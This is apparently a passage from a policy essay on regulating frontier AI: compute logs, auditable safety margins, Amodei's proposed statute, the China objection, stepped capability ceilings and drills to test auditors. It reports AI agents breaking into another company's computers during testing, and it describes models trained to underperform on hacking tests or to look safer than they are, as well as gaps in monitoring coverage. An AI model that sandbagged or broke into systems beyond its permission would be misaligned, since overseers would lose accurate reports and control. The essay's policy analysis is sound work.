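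A company could avoid this pattern by generating a large stock of attempts with an unchanging model and training on them later. AI Futures considers stockpiled data one of the biggest weaknesses of even a complete pause on frontier training. The auditor would therefore have to trace the transcripts from the job that produced them to any job that trained on them. Larsen and Dean's log would record whether a job's output feeds into training, but a company could leave that field blank, or fill it in truthfully and decide a month later to train on the output. AI could do much of the tracing, and AI Futures notes that auditors could wipe an AI reviewer's memory afterwards to protect private data.

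An auditor would have to do more to enforce a safety margin than a fixed rule. The auditor would test unreleased models, attack the safeguards, and look for signs that the company had trained a model to appear safer than it was. The auditor would also check that the manager responsible for withdrawing a dangerous model had the power to do so, and then decide whether the findings together showed a sufficient margin.

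Auditing safety margins would also require the compute log. Larsen and Dean argue that almost every slowdown proposal benefits from one, because a company could apply its safeguards on some of its chips and hide or misreport the rest. If monitors read every attempt on 95% of the machines, an excellent monitoring score doesn't cover the other 5%. A regime based on margins is therefore harder to audit than a compute rule in nearly every respect.

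Mowshowitz doubts that written assessments would constrain an unwilling company. He expects xAI or Meta could meet almost any risk-reporting requirement without taking it seriously, and he thinks Anthropic could too, since it wrote one framework to comply with California's law alongside the policy it actually follows. He had more hope for embedded evaluators, but he is disappointed by the limited access companies have given them so far, partly to protect trade secrets.

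### Shared rules and federal law

In an essay published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman argue that a careful company has a strong interest in rules that also apply to its rivals. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want shared limits so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and that they cite the competitive disadvantage from OpenAI's own pause in September. Like Pachocki's essay, theirs doesn't specify a first limit. It also leaves open how limits would be enforced.

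Companies can't easily settle this among themselves either. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. The risk is serious enough that three lawyers wrote a guide for AI companies, Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026). A statute would remove most of that risk and also apply to companies that refused to join a pact.

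Anthropic asked for such a statute on the same day. Amodei's essay sets out five principles for companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News lists in full:

- a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model, starts using it internally or releases it, and public disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory tests and audits by government agencies or licensed third parties
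- independent evaluators with access close to an employee's
- a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors
- safety and security standards that rise with capability, which the authorities could enforce by blocking training or deployment

Most of this is a safety margin written into law, though the fourth item sets one fixed limit. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined administrative process when deciding what to block, so that they can't decide arbitrarily or in secret. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because people know so little about how to assess risk. He still supports the power to block, because he trusts the companies even less to judge their own risks.

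The first principle has a gap because a company could argue that another long RL run on an old base model doesn't create a "new frontier model". OpenAI may have built models on the same base model for 18 months. A bill would need to require a fresh assessment for any RL run that exceeds a certain size or raises test scores by a certain amount.

Anthropic had proposed more specific numbers in June, alongside Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to report on risk at least every six months and on serious security incidents within 15 days. Compute would only help determine which companies need an assessment, much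 as Koessler and colleagues recommend, and the assessment would determine what a company may do.

METR's six-month interval between reports is long, though. At the same growth rate, and with two months to build safeguards, ability would grow fourfold before a company had responded, so the interval would require a buffer of 14. The November principles improve on this by adding assessments whenever a new model starts training or internal use.

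Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. Liability would give a company some reason to keep a larger margin than the law required. Mowshowitz agrees with both proposals but thinks liability alone isn't enough.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the response to the proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Observer's opinion piece *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I.* (2026) proposes leaving development alone and testing models only before release, as regulators do with new drugs. But unlike a drug in a laboratory, an AI model can break into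 another company's computers while it is being tested. OpenAI's agents did this in July, and a rule on releases would have come too late to prevent it.

### The objection about China

President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might otherwise close the gap. InfoCom reports that Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and do more to prevent Chinese companies from stealing or copying American models. This would give American companies time to be more careful.

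AI Futures adds that racing may not preserve the lead. American companies can't yet keep out a determined government's spies, so China could obtain a dangerous model soon after an American company built it. If American companies slowed down while they improved their security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most. This is plausible, but it depends on security improving during the slowdown.

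A waiting period would probably fit within the United States' present lead over China. AI Futures thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay.

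A safety margin is harder to fit into a fixed lead, because no one knows how long a company will need to demonstrate one. If it takes three years, the government will face strong pressure to relax the rule, and AI Futures would let it relax the risk limit if China sped up. That exception is structured much like the one in Anthropic's February policy. Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, and that the United States therefore probably needs an agreement with China.

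An agreement would need some trust, and the two replies to the objection conflict on this point. Observer reports that China has expressed concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up. Tighter export controls would make that easier to believe. Lifland would have the United States pause first to show that it is serious, and take measures against China only if negotiations failed.

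### A ceiling that rises when a company shows its margin

Fixed rules and safety margins fail in different ways, so combining them could work better than using either alone. A regulator could set a crude ceiling at about the present level and raise it one step each time a company demonstrates an adequate margin. Pachocki's proposal has this form, with pretraining loss as the ceiling and better monitoring as the condition for passing it.

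If a model is tested every few months, the buffer has to allow for its improvement between tests. If the pace of development doubles, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, the buffer rises from 8 to 20. With a stepped ceiling, a company can't train past the next step until it passes another test. If each step allows ability to double at most, the buffer is 3.5 times 2, or about 7, however fast the industry is moving. The company would also have a reason to pay for better tests, since they would reduce the 3.5.

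The combination also keeps the old ceiling in force during a dispute, because assessors must approve each step before the ceiling rises. If they instead had to intervene to stop a company, training would continue while they disagreed. A mistaken approval would also allow the company only one more step, rather than letting it train indefinitely.

The safety margin depends on each step increasing a model's ability to no more than about double, and compute is too loose a measure to guarantee this. A better RL method could turn an expected doubling into a tenfold increase. The regulator could respond by testing models partway through each step and making the next step smaller after an overshoot. A waiting period would also help by keeping a surprisingly capable model from speeding up work on the next one.

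In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz describes a related difficulty with the computer scientist Boaz Barak's hope of keeping people in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Mowshowitz says this approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. A stepped ceiling partly solves this by specifying what a company must show before each step, instead of the right speed. Those requirements are easier to write down but still open to pressure. If assessors approved every application, the ceiling would do little more than cause a short delay.

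Westover's preferred order of steps reduces this danger somewhat. He would start immediately with a crude restriction, such as a six-month wait before a new model may help with AI research or a cap on the compute that companies spend on such research, and meanwhile develop a science of risk assessment. The first step would then require no safety case, and companies that wanted the restriction loosened would need that science to succeed.

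### Checking the tests and the auditors

Evaluators could find out within a year or two whether anyone can measure a safety margin well enough. For each new model, they would publish an upper limit on its abilities that they were 95% confident it didn't exceed. A year later, other evaluators would test the same model again, using better tools and further training to bring out anything the first team had missed. Out of 20 models, about one should exceed its limit. If five did, the limits were almost certainly too low, because accurate 95% limits would fail that often in only about one in 400 groups of 20 models. Regulators could then enlarge the margins by the amount the first team had typically missed.

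Auditors could go through a similar exercise. With the regulator's knowledge, a company would disguise a small RL run as customer service. Auditors who missed it would not be ready to enforce a limit on RL. The company would also train another model to underperform on hacking tests, and auditors who missed that would not be ready to enforce a safety margin. Two teams should also assess the same company independently. If they regularly disagreed about whether it could continue, decisions under a legal margin would depend mostly on which team the company got.

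None of these exercises would show whether officials can refuse a powerful company. The clearest evidence that they can would be a regulator's decision to block a commercially valuable RL run because the safety margin was too small, if that decision survived the company's appeal.
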